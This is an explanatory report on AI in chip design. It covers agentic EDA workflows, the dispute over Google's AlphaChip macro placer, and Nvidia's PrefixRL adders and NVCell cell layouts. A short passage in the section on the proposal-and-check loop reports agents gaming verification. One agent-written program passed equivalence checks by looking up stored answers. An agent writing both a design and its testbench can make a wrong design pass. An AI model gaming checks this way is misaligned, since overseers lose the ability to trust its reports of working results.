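# AI Agents in Chip Design: How Much They Speed It Up, What They Design That People Did Not, and What This Means for AI Hardware

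## How a chip is designed and what agents add

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software engineers use to describe, check, lay out and approve a chip before a factory makes it. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, far too many to draw by hand, so nearly every step of its design uses this software. For decades, engineers ran the tools themselves. They wrote the description of a circuit, started a program, read its report and decided what to change. Since 2025, EDA companies, start-ups and AI laboratories have given growing parts of that work to agents, which are language models that plan, run tools, read the results and continue over many steps towards a goal. In 2026, agents designed whole small processors. How much time they save depends on which steps older software had left to people and how quickly an agent can check whether its work is correct.

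### From specification to factory

One small circuit is enough to show the whole path: an adder for two 32-bit numbers, a part found in almost every processor.

Chip design begins with a specification, which Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026), in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, describe as a collection of documents, slides and notes that state functions, performance targets and assumptions. The team then settles the architecture, which is the processor's behaviour visible to software. For example, an add instruction takes two 32-bit numbers and returns their sum. The microarchitecture is how the processor's internal parts are organised to do this. It might use a single adder that must deliver its result within one clock cycle, which lasts 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at a clock speed of one gigahertz. Teams usually also write a model of the processor's behaviour in an ordinary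 programming language such as C++, and later compare the hardware with it.

Engineers then write the register-transfer level code, or RTL, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog. RTL describes the chip's logic clock cycle by clock cycle. The main line of the adder's code is `sum <= a + b`, which means that the storage element `sum` takes the value of `a` plus `b` at the next clock tick. It does not specify which gates do the addition.

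Verification means showing, by simulation and proof, that a design meets its specification. In simulation, a test program (a testbench) feeds numbers into the RTL and compares each answer with the expected one. Simulation cannot cover every case, because two 32-bit inputs allow 2^64 combinations, and a simulator testing a billion a second would need almost 600 years. Formal tools instead prove mathematically that two descriptions agree for every input, which works well for an adder and less well for a whole processor. Teams therefore also test large designs before manufacture on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that runs the design more slowly than the finished chip would. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) puts verification at roughly 47% of engineering effort, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle.

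Next, a logic synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist by choosing and connecting standard cells, which are small, pre-drawn logic gates and storage elements. The simplest netlist for the adder works like addition on paper. A group of five gates adds one column of digits and passes the carry to the next column, and 32 such groups in a row add the two numbers. Each column needs the carry from the one before it, so in the worst case a signal passes through 65 gates one after another. A carry-lookahead adder uses extra gates to work out the carries in advance. It is faster but larger, and it generally uses more power. Engineers refer to power, performance and area together as PPA, and much of chip design consists of trading one against the others.

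Place and route decides where each component sits on the chip and how the wires run. It starts with a floorplan, which fixes the outline and the positions of the macros (large pre-designed blocks, such as memories, each placed as one piece). Placement software then arranges the standard cells in rows, ideally with neighbouring columns of the adder side by side so that the carry wires stay short. Next, the tools build the clock tree, a branching network that brings the clock signal to every storage element. Global routing then plans the rough course of the wires, and detailed routing draws them exactly. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD*, a guide to an open-source tool chain, lists fifteen scripted steps from the first reading of the Verilog to the finished wiring.

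The exact length of each wire is known only after routing, so earlier timing estimates can be wrong. Suppose that each gate in the simple adder takes 12 picoseconds. The longest path then takes 780 picoseconds, which fits within the 1,000-picosecond clock cycle. If the wires add another 5 picoseconds per gate, the path takes 1,105 picoseconds, and the sum arrives 105 picoseconds late. Timing closure means changing the design until every signal arrives within one clock cycle. The team can use stronger cells, move cells closer together, switch to carry-lookahead, or return to the RTL and spread the addition over two cycles. Any of these changes may slow another path, so the team has to repeat the timing analysis after each one.

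Before a design goes to the factory, it passes final checks called signoff. The open-source tool chain OpenROAD first calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of the wires from the layout, then repeats the timing analysis with those values. It then checks that the shapes in the layout follow the factory's rules, such as those on width and spacing, and that they form the same circuit as the netlist. The rules and electrical models come in a process design kit (PDK), which describes one manufacturing process. Real kits for advanced processes are confidential, so researchers often use ASAP7, an academic kit for a 7 nm process that no factory runs.

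The result is a GDSII file, which contains the geometric shapes for every layer of the chip. Tape-out is the release of that design for manufacture. If the finished chip has a serious fault, the company may need to manufacture a corrected version. This is called a respin, and according to Youngman and colleagues it can cost millions of dollars and take several months.

### What software already did

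Software was doing most of this work long before language models. Researchers had invented automatic placement, routing, timing analysis and logic synthesis by the early 1980s. Given a target clock speed, a synthesis program can choose between a simple adder and a lookahead adder. Scripts can also run the whole sequence from RTL to GDSII. The OpenROAD project began in June 2018 under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme aimed for OpenROAD to complete a layout within 24 hours, with no human in the loop and no loss of PPA. A log published by VLSIDA shows the opening steps taking about zero seconds each on a tiny test circuit that finds greatest common divisors.

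So an AI system that "takes a design from RTL to GDSII" may have done only what a script could do. Scripts left the work around the tools to people. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as writing constraints, launching tools, inspecting reports and revising the design, with much of the knowledge of when to accept a result lying in expert practice. People also had to write the specification and the RTL.

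### Three kinds of AI

The term "AI for chip design" covers three rather different things.

Learned optimisers use machine learning to improve one step. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) gives two examples from industrial use, programs that place macros and programs that search for good design-tool settings. A learned optimiser might find positions for the adder's cells that shorten its wires, but it could not rewrite the line of Verilog or notice that the specification is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues point out that such methods typically work within a predefined task, data format and objective.

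When an engineer asks a language model for a 32-bit adder, the model returns Verilog in a single pass. The engineer then runs the tools and decides what to do about the errors. Youngman and colleagues call a model in this role a Generator, and argue that its training rewards plausible text rather than working hardware. They cite a 2025 benchmark in which 44.2% of the designs that passed a testbench failed a formal equivalence check. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the gap between the two tests also arises because testbenches can miss errors on inputs that weren't tested.

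Agents run the tools themselves and act on the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and sub-agents. Liu and colleagues found 115 such systems in the research literature up to August 2026, only one of them from 2023. They excluded conventional machine learning and one-shot prompting, so the count covers agents in roughly the sense used here. Of these systems, 88 rely on some harness mechanism and only 23 retrain the language model, so most of the research has gone into connecting models to existing tools. EDA companies now sell agents as well.

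The surveys differ on what counts as an agent. Youngman and colleagues reserve the word Agent for a system that repairs its output within a fixed sequence of steps, and use Orchestrator for one that decides which tools to run and when to return to an earlier stage. Zang and colleagues borrow the idea of levels from self-driving cars. Manual layout is level 0, algorithmic tools are level 1 and predictive machine learning is level 2. At level 3 agents carry out tasks while people monitor them, and at level 4 people state only what they want. But the survey's overview table also gives the role of "Agent" to AlphaChip, Google's learned optimiser for placing macros. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long called any program that learns by trial an agent, and this broader use makes claims about "agents designing chips" easy to misread.

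### The loop of proposal and check

Liu and colleagues describe the basic cycle as proposal, action, check, feedback and revision. For example, with the adder that missed its deadline by 105 picoseconds, the agent reads the timing report and finds that the slow path follows the carries. It proposes lookahead logic for the upper sixteen columns and edits the RTL. A compiler checks the syntax, and an equivalence checker proves that the new version gives the same sums as the old one. The agent reruns synthesis, placement and routing, and the timing tool reports that the path is now late by, say, 10 picoseconds. The agent tries stronger cells at two points and runs the tools again, and the path meets its deadline. If the adder now exceeds its allotted area, the agent drops the change and tries another.

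Agents run quick checks before slow ones. Zang and colleagues distinguish a fast inner loop, in which compiler messages reveal syntax errors, from a slow outer loop, in which simulation and formal verification find functional errors. Even the simplest feedback helps. RTLFixer, an early system covered by Liu and colleagues, combined compiler messages with stored human advice on common errors and raised the share of syntactically correct code from 73% to 93%.

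A language model can make any number of wrong guesses in this loop, even though chips tolerate no errors, provided that a design leaves the loop only after conventional tools have passed it. An equivalence checker, for example, gives a definite answer about an adder. Few kinds of professional work offer such checks, and no program can establish that a legal brief is sound. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used AI to sort 2,380 core EDA research papers by title and abstract, and classed 97.7% as "computationally closed", meaning that the research can be run and evaluated on a computer. The same tools can also be used to train models. *InCoder-32B* (2026) describes a code model whose training signals came from Verilog simulators and a synthesis program.

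However, passing a check establishes only the property that the check tests. Zhu and colleagues asked agents to invent a general method for optimising circuits on FPGAs. One early program passed hundreds of execution and equivalence checks, but it was looking up stored solutions for inputs it recognised. Every circuit it returned was correct, but inputs missing from the archive revealed that it had no general method. A related risk arises when one model writes both the design and its test. If the specification requires an adder to cap sums at the maximum value, but the agent writes both the adder and its testbench as if sums should wrap around to zero, the test will pass even though the design is wrong. Liu and colleagues list this problem among the field's open questions. An independently written test or reference model reduces the risk but takes extra work to write.

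The time each check takes also limits what agents can do. Zhu and colleagues observe that a check lasting seconds permits a different kind of search from a layout run lasting hours. At five seconds per check, an agent can test 720 candidates in an hour. *AgenticPD* (Ren, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that adjust the settings for floorplan, placement, clock tree and global routing, with up to 20 tries per design. Detailed routing took a median of 38 to 75 minutes per try, so including it every time would have added 13 to 25 hours. The agents instead relied on the timing estimate available after global routing, and only the best candidate went on to detailed routing.

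That shortcut worked because the early estimate ranked the candidates much as the final analysis did, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.93 on the three designs where the team checked every candidate. The system achieved the best timing on all six test cases. It increased clock speed over the standard flow by anywhere from under 1% to 14%, on small circuits of about 13,000 to 54,000 cells. On a large chip, each run takes longer and a poor estimate wastes more time. The final check, on the manufactured chip, takes months and is far too expensive to put inside a loop.

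### Amdahl's law

Agents, then, will speed up some parts of a project much more than others. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward for parallel computers in 1967, gives the effect on the whole:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that goes faster and s is how many times faster it goes. If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, that part shrinks to 8% of the original time and the other 20% stays the same, so the project takes 28% as long as before, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if agents did their 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster.

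If agents made verification ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole design process would go about 1.7 times faster using the 47% estimate of p and about 2.2 times faster using the 60% estimate.

The speedup also depends on whether one measures labour or calendar time. One can express a saving in labour as a number of effective designers, meaning the unaided engineers who would do the same work in the same time as a team with agents. Ten engineers who work 3.6 times faster with agents count as 36 effective designers. Calendar time may fall much less, because hours of routing and months in the factory delay the chip but take hardly any labour. For the same project, p can therefore be large when one counts engineers' hours and small when one counts the days until the chip arrives.

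## Google's AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

In 2020, engineers still placed a chip's largest components mostly by hand, although software had long handled the rest of the layout. That year, Google researchers presented a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to place these components by trial and error. They reported that it produced layouts in hours that were as good as or better than those of Google's own engineers. AlphaChip is a learned optimiser that does not change a chip's logic, whereas Google's later coding agent, AlphaEvolve, rewrote part of a circuit in one of the company's AI chips. Researchers inside and outside Google have disputed AlphaChip's results since 2022.

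### The placement problem

Designers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a compute unit. One block can hold several hundred macros, mostly memories, among hundreds of thousands of standard cells or more. The macros go down first, and their positions largely determine how long the wires will be. Before routing, programs estimate the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around its pins and adding the width to the height:

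estimated length = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), for example, fit in a box 3 wide and 4 high, which gives an estimated wire length of 3 + 4 = 7. Moving a memory shortens some connections and lengthens others, and tightly packed macros leave no room for the cells and wires that have to go between them. There are also too many arrangements to try them all. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the Nature paper that started the dispute, calculates that 1,000 clusters of components can be placed on 1,000 grid cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, while Go has about 10^360 positions. According to the paper, engineers worked on a floorplan for months and waited up to 72 hours for design tools to evaluate each version.

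Automatic methods already existed. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, starts with any layout, makes random changes and keeps the improvements. It sometimes also keeps a change that makes the layout worse, which helps it escape dead ends. Analytical placers move all the components at once. One of them, RePlAce from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treats components as electric charges that push each other apart.

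### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip treats the task as a game for one player. It lays a grid over the block, groups the standard cells into clusters, and places the macros one at a time. At each turn a neural network called the policy gives every grid cell a probability, and a mask excludes the cells where the macro would break a hard limit on density or cover a blocked area. After the last macro, a simpler algorithm positions the clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs. Only then does the policy receive a reward:

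reward = −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density)

Congestion is an estimate of how crowded the wiring will be, and density is how tightly components fill each part of the grid. Every move before the last earns zero. The program plays the game repeatedly, and training makes the moves that led to good scores more likely.

A graph neural network converts the circuit into numbers that the policy can use. Each macro or cluster is a node, with a list of numbers for its type, size, position and connections. In each round, the network updates the numbers for every connection using the two nodes it joins, then updates those for every node using the average of its connections. After several rounds, a node's numbers also reflect the components around it. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network to predict the reward of 10,000 placements, so that it would learn features that carry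 over from one chip to another.

The whole policy then trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's AI accelerators. The two sides later argued over this pre-training. For each new block, the policy trained for up to six more hours on that block alone.

### What Google reported

Mirhoseini and colleagues described AlphaChip's floorplans as "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They compared AlphaChip with RePlAce and with human layouts on five TPU blocks. The production team behind the human layouts had refined them over several weeks with feedback from a commercial tool, according to the preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

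The published numbers are more mixed than that description. On all five blocks, the latest signal missed its deadline by less in AlphaChip's layout than in the human one (84 picoseconds versus 136 on the first block). But the total lateness of all signals was worse in AlphaChip's layout on three of the five. AlphaChip's wires were shorter than the engineers' on three blocks and slightly longer on two, and RePlAce produced shorter wires than AlphaChip on three.

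Google still used AlphaChip in its products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the sixth TPU generation, and seven in Google's Axion processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that MediaTek, a chip company, extended the method for its own chips. It also charts AlphaChip's average reduction in wirelength for each TPU generation, compared with the TPU team's placements. Google has not published how much AlphaChip improved the power use or speed of any finished chip.

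### The critics' case

The first detailed challenge came from within Google. In 2022 a group of its researchers wrote a paper, never formally published, that gave simulated annealing two extra kinds of move and a better starting layout. They tested it against AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits, and annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time. Google refused to let them publish the paper because an internal committee had found that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say that simple scripts produced much better results for AlphaChip than the paper reported.

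The second came from UCSD, where Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* twice, first for a 2023 conference and again, after Google raised objections, for a journal article accepted in December 2025. The 2023 version used public processor designs in 45 nm and 12 nm technologies. Annealing and a commercial placer from Cadence, a large EDA company, both outperformed Google's released code.

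Igor Markov, a placement specialist, combined the two studies in *The False Dawn* (2023) and its 2024 journal version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, and argued that the Nature paper had not improved on existing methods. He also objected to the paper's methods and reporting. The paper did not report how many macros the five TPU blocks contained, how full the blocks were, or the final chip measurements for annealing. Its six-hour figure left out pre-training. The experiments ran RePlAce on clustered circuits, although RePlAce was designed for unclustered ones. The paper also did not mention that the clustering procedure used component positions from a commercial tool, which could have given AlphaChip a head start.

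Markov suggested that Google might be "dogfooding" its method in TPUs by using it on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project, and report that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts even after they outscored the engineers' own. Production use is good evidence that the layouts were sound, but it doesn't show how simulated annealing would have done on the same blocks.

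### Google's reply and the second test

Goldie and colleagues answered with a list of faults in the 2023 experiment, and Cheng and colleagues designed their second one around that list.

The main complaint about the 2023 experiment was that it used no pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to testing the Go program AlphaGo on its first ever game. On Ariane, a small open-source processor, they had needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results a pre-trained policy reached in six. The UCSD group had followed Google's published instructions, which at the time included no pre-trained model and described results from scratch as comparable. For the second test, the group used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. On Ariane, training from scratch took about as long as starting from that model. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, training from scratch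 failed and the pre-trained model succeeded, so pre-training does matter on large blocks. Even there, annealing produced an estimated wirelength 12% shorter than the pre-trained model did, and took 10 hours rather than 189.

Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 test used too little computing power. It ran 26 programs to gather experience, compared with 512 in the Nature paper, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped before training had converged. An earlier paper from Google's team had recommended the 8-processor setup and found that extra experience-gathering programs mainly save time. The second test ran 256 of these programs, again on 8 processors, and doubled the number of training rounds. Some of its runs still failed to converge, and two runs with identical settings on the same machine could end differently.

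Later results supported Google in the dispute over the commercial tool's starting positions. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues had found that these positions shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied that all the components in the comparison had been piled into one corner, which spoiled the clusters, and that leaving the positions out made no difference on a TPU block. With the newer code, the UCSD group also found no benefit. The routed wires totalled 1.03 metres with the positions and 0.98 metres without them.

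Critics also objected that the tests used old manufacturing technology, because wiring problems differ below 10 nm. Cheng and colleagues added tests on ASAP7, an academic 7 nm design kit that does not represent a real factory process, and on the one 7 nm design that Google has published. Google's file lacks the information needed for full routing, so the most advanced processes tested through routing are still a real 12 nm process and ASAP7.

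Google made its own comparison with commercial tools in May 2020, when its engineers ranked placements of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google cannot publish the details under the tools' licences. Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare their 2020 method with commercial software released years later. In response, Cheng and colleagues ran the 2019 version of Cadence's placer on Ariane in ASAP7. Its wires were 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its total lateness was somewhat worse.

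In nine test cases, covering three processor designs in each of three technologies, simulated annealing produced shorter routed wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, while AlphaChip had less total lateness in six. Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have reproduced the annealing results. This is strong evidence that, on public designs and with Google's public code, AlphaChip is not superhuman and ordinary methods do as well or better with far less computing.

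### Nature's review and the closed data

In September 2023 Nature attached a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and began a second round of peer review. The expert who had written an admiring commentary for the journal retracted it, as DatacenterDynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports. Goldie and colleagues say an editor wrote to them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 Nature removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Markov objects that the addendum offers only one more undisclosed TPU block and a pre-trained model without its training data, so nobody can rule out that the training examples included a test circuit.

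A Google researcher who had questioned the work had also sued the company after it dismissed him, and his complaint alleged fraud. Goldie and colleagues cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher had admitted having no evidence for his suspicion of fraud. Nature let the paper stand, but its editors did not test AlphaChip against annealing.

Almost everyone in the dispute has a stake in it. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and that he co-wrote the unpublished Google paper that he presented as a separate evaluation. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce. These ties would matter less if everyone could run the same experiment.

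Outsiders still cannot test AlphaChip on the TPU blocks, because Google has not released the circuits on which its original claim rests. Google describes AlphaChip as fully open source and has released the code of its learning method, though two supporting functions are available only as compiled programs. The UCSD group has not published all its data either. Goldie and colleagues say they asked the group more than ten times for the circuit files behind its 2023 results, and the group can publish its 12 nm results only as ratios, to protect the factory's confidential data. Two teams inside Google had access to the real blocks and came to opposite conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell which was right, so whether AlphaChip beat the best alternative on TPUs in 2020 remains open.

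Madden, who wrote an early paper on placement benchmarks, told Communications of the ACM that public test circuits let companies run their secret methods in private and publish only the results. However, Google may have an advantage on its own chips that such circuits do not capture, because it trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs and then applies it to their successors. Markov notes that in Google's follow-up study, training on earlier versions of the same circuit improved quality a little, while training on varied blocks only saved time.

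### After AlphaChip

Researchers have since examined the method's weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs many attempts to learn a little. If a policy places 300 macros and then receives a single score, that score gives little indication of which placements were good. The paper also lists factors besides wirelength that affect a macro's best position, including power delivery and the clearance around each macro, and favours learning the reward from human experts' layouts over writing a fixed formula. The title implies that reinforcement learning has yet to achieve expert-level placement.

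Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in 2022 and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims at the whole design process. In *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, Peddie describes the company's pitch as cutting chip design from years to weeks, then using the better chips to train better AI. Investors put in $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, less than two months after the company's public launch, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding* (2026). Nvidia's venture arm was one of the investors. The company had fewer than ten employees at the time, according to Peddie.

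Ricursive Intelligence's main technical release so far is a language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a 65-billion-parameter model that cost $32 million to develop and scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. That was the best score for an American model with downloadable weights. A private variant runs the company's chip design platform, so AlphaChip's lead authors have moved from optimising one step of chip design to building agents that could work across many. The announcement contains no power, timing or area figures for any chip, and skill at the command line is at most indirect evidence of skill at chip design.

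### Baselines, effort and the final measure

The score that AlphaChip optimises is only a proxy for the qualities that matter in a finished chip. MemPool Group, the largest 7 nm design in the second UCSD test, shows how far the two can diverge. It has 324 macros and about 2.5 million standard cells. Cheng and colleagues measured each layout after full routing. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total lateness (ns) | Hours |
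|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.06 | 27.2 | 1,402 | 629 | 113 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.14 | 26.9 | 1,402 | 941 | 10 |
| RePlAce | 1.59 | 26.2 | 1,387 | 820 | 0.6 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.54 | 23.3 | 1,343 | 225 | 1.1 |
| Human experts | 1.61 | 24.6 | 1,354 | 193 | under 12 |

AlphaChip has the best proxy cost but the longest wires, while the human experts have the least total lateness despite the worst proxy cost. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, the rank correlation between proxy cost and routed wirelength was 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the correlation with total lateness was only 0.09. Goldie and colleagues reply that useful training signals often correlate only weakly with the real goal, as when a language model learns by guessing the next word. That is a fair defence of the training method, but it does not justify treating proxy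 cost as proof that one layout is better than another. Even the Nature paper's timing figures came from a stage before detailed routing.

Timing results also vary from run to run. Nine AlphaChip runs on the same circuit had total lateness between 60 and 355 nanoseconds, so a single run on each of five blocks can make either side look better by chance.

A claim to beat an older method depends just as much on how well the older method is set up. For their second test, Cheng and colleagues improved their own program for annealing, a forty-year-old method, with a technique from 1994 that periodically copies the best layouts over the worst ones. This lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% while using a quarter of the processors. A method that had beaten their 2023 program by 15% would have lost to the improved one on some circuits.

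A comparison should also count the computing each method uses. In the Nature paper, the final run on one block took up to 96 worker-hours, where a worker is one GPU with ten CPUs, and pre-training took 960. Pre-training adds little per block if it serves hundreds of blocks, but 192 worker-hours per block if it serves only five. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, one AlphaChip run on the 45 nm version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor, costs about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. The same money would pay for almost sixty annealing runs, and an engineer could keep the best result.

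## Circuits that human designers had not found

AlphaChip's layouts of large blocks were not clearly better than those older methods could produce. People and machines are easier to compare on smaller circuits, because a program can build and measure thousands of versions of an adder or a radio component. In several cases, machines have found circuits that no designer had drawn. The gains range from less than 1% to about 30%, and much of that variation comes from how people had previously designed that kind of circuit.

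### The size of the design space

Even a simple processor has far more possible versions than anyone could test. Sankaralingam (2026), in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, imagines one with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 parameters, such as the size of a cache, that can each take ten values. The number of possible designs is

2^20 × 10^30 ≈ 10^36

Testing all 10^36 designs at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10^19 years. (The paper gives the number of designs as 10^39, but its later remark that people sample 10^-36 of the space fits the smaller number.)

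People cope with such spaces by learning patterns. Sankaralingam estimates that a talented architect learns 50 to 100 patterns over a career. For each generation of chips, a large company simulates thousands of settings but explores only 50 to 100 structurally different designs, and the whole industry explores perhaps 1,000. Sankaralingam concludes that human intuition is inadequate for the task and predicts that within two years, purely human architecture research will be as obsolete as human chess players are against engines.

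Trying a tiny share of a huge design space can still be enough to find a good design, though. If a company tried 100 designs at random, the chance that at least one was among the best 1% would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 1,000 designs, the chance would be above 99.99%. These chances don't depend on the size of the space. Whether such a search is enough depends on how much better the very best designs are than merely good ones, which can't be determined by counting designs.

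Sankaralingam has better evidence in an idea that the industry missed for years, which is to use different chips for the two phases of running a language model. The model first processes the prompt, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which mostly keeps the memory busy. Chips specialised for each phase could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput, yet every major company kept shipping a single design for both. Researchers formally described the split only in 2024. The example shows that experts can overlook a large and fairly simple improvement, but it is weaker evidence that machines can find what experts miss, because people found this idea too.

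### Nvidia's adders

Engineers have studied adders since the 1950s, and the fastest ones rest on a neat piece of algebra. Two bits describe what each column of an addition does with a carry. The first, g, is 1 if the column generates a carry by itself, because both digits are 1. The second, p, is 1 if the column would pass on a carry that arrived from the right, because exactly one digit is 1. An operator then merges two neighbouring groups of columns into one, where group 2 is the group on the left:

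(g2, p2) ∘ (g1, p1) = (g2 or (p2 and g1), p2 and p1)

The merged group generates a carry if its left part generates one, or if its right part generates one and the left part passes it on. The group passes on an incoming carry only if both parts would pass it on.

Take 11 + 6, which is 1011 + 0110 in binary. From left to right, the four columns have the pairs (0,1), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Merging the two left columns gives (0,1), so together they pass a carry on. Merging the two right columns gives (1,0), so together they generate one. Merging the two results gives

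(0,1) ∘ (1,0) = (0 or (1 and 1), 1 and 0) = (1,0)

A carry therefore leaves the leftmost column, as it should, because 17 does not fit into four bits.

Designers are free to choose the grouping because it doesn't affect the answer. An adder needs the carry out of every column. A four-bit adder can merge one column at a time from right to left, which takes three operators in three successive steps. It can also merge the left pair and the right pair at the same time, then combine the results in a second step. This version needs four operators but only two steps, so it is faster and larger.

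At 32 bits, the same choice has far more options. Merging one column at a time takes 31 operators in 31 steps. A structure that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 takes 80 operators in only five steps, but some of its operators have to drive up to 16 others, which slows them down. The Kogge-Stone adder of 1973 avoids that problem but uses 129 operators. Circuits that compute carries in this way are called prefix adders, and the well-known ones have regular patterns that a person can draw from a rule. Irregular ones are far more numerous. A 32-bit adder has 465 positions where an operator is optional, which gives 2^465, or about 10^140, possible arrangements, although some are not legal circuits.

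Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained a learned optimiser at Nvidia to explore this space. It represents the adder as a grid, with one cell for each possible group of columns, and a neural network reads the grid much as it would read an image. In each turn the program adds or deletes one operator. If the change leaves another operator without an input, a repair routine fills the gap, so every design it reaches adds correctly. A synthesis program then turns the new version into gates and measures it, and the reward has two parts:

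reward = (area before − area after, delay before − delay after)

The network learns to predict how much area and delay each possible change will eventually save. The program then picks the change with the highest weighted sum of the two savings. Roy and colleagues trained versions with 15 different weightings, so that some specialised in small adders and others in fast ones. Training for 64-bit adders took about 500,000 steps over five days, with 192 processes running synthesis in parallel.

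With open-source tools and a 45 nm cell library, the 32-bit adders were 2 to 8% smaller than the best alternatives of equal speed at most delay targets, and up to 16.0% smaller at tight targets. The gains were larger at 64 bits, typically 12 to 20% in the middle of the delay range and 30.2% at most. Roy and colleagues then ran seven of their designs through a commercial tool with an 8 nm industrial library. The designs were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders except at the tightest delay target, even though the program had never trained on that process.

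In a talk covered by PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, described the results as "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with" and said they were 20 or 30% better than human ones. That range is at the upper end of the published savings. Dally also said that the program aims for low power, but Roy and colleagues left power out because simulating it took too much computing. PrefixRL beat both human designs and earlier programs that used simulated annealing or pruning rules to search for irregular adders.

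PrefixRL's advantage came largely from using synthesis results at every step, which are much closer to the real circuit than the simple formulas for area and delay that earlier searches had often optimised. In one experiment, Roy and colleagues trained another version on such a formula instead. Its adders scored better on the formula than the ones that annealing had found, but after synthesis they did worse than Sklansky's structure from 1960. As with AlphaChip's proxy cost, a good score on the formula was a poor guide to the finished circuit.

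### Standard cells overnight

Nvidia also uses machine learning on standard cells, the components from which synthesis builds an adder. Every manufacturing process needs its own cell library. A cell has one row for each of the two types of transistor, and all cells in a library have the same height, so the designer's main goal is to make each cell as narrow as possible. The wires must also meet the factory's rules on shapes and spacing, which have become more numerous and interdependent with each generation.

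*NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) places the transistors in a cell using simulated annealing, an older method that swaps, moves and flips them. The program scores each arrangement on its width, how easy the wiring looks and whether it breaks any technical limits. This can take more than an hour for large cells, so the team also trained a neural network to place transistors from left to right in seconds. The network matched the annealing program's width on 84% of the cells it had not been trained on.

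A genetic algorithm then plans the wiring. It keeps a population of possible wirings, combines pieces of the better ones and connects whatever is still missing. A second trained program then repairs rule violations in the lowest layer of metal by adding one small piece of metal at a time. It receives a small penalty for each step and a large reward for clearing violations. A separate checker decides whether the layout obeys the rules, so nobody has to translate them into equations for the program. Ren and colleagues trained the repair program on a single storage cell, and it worked on every other cell they tried. Violations arise between neighbouring wires, so the same local patterns recur across the cell library.

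NVCell produced clean layouts for 92% of more than 1,000 cells in an industrial library. Of these, 15% were narrower than the library's own version, under 2% were wider, and the rest had the same width. The narrower cells included some important ones, such as arithmetic cells and storage elements. But the library's designers had not aimed for minimum width in every cell, so the 15% may overstate how often they had failed to find a narrower layout.

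The saving in labour is much larger. According to Dally, moving Nvidia's library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells to a new process used to take eight people about ten months, or four to five hours per cell at 160 working hours a month. NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU, and its cells match or improve on the engineers' in size, power and delay. Dally was describing a later version of NVCell. The version in the 2021 paper failed on 8% of cells, which would have left at least 200 for people to finish.

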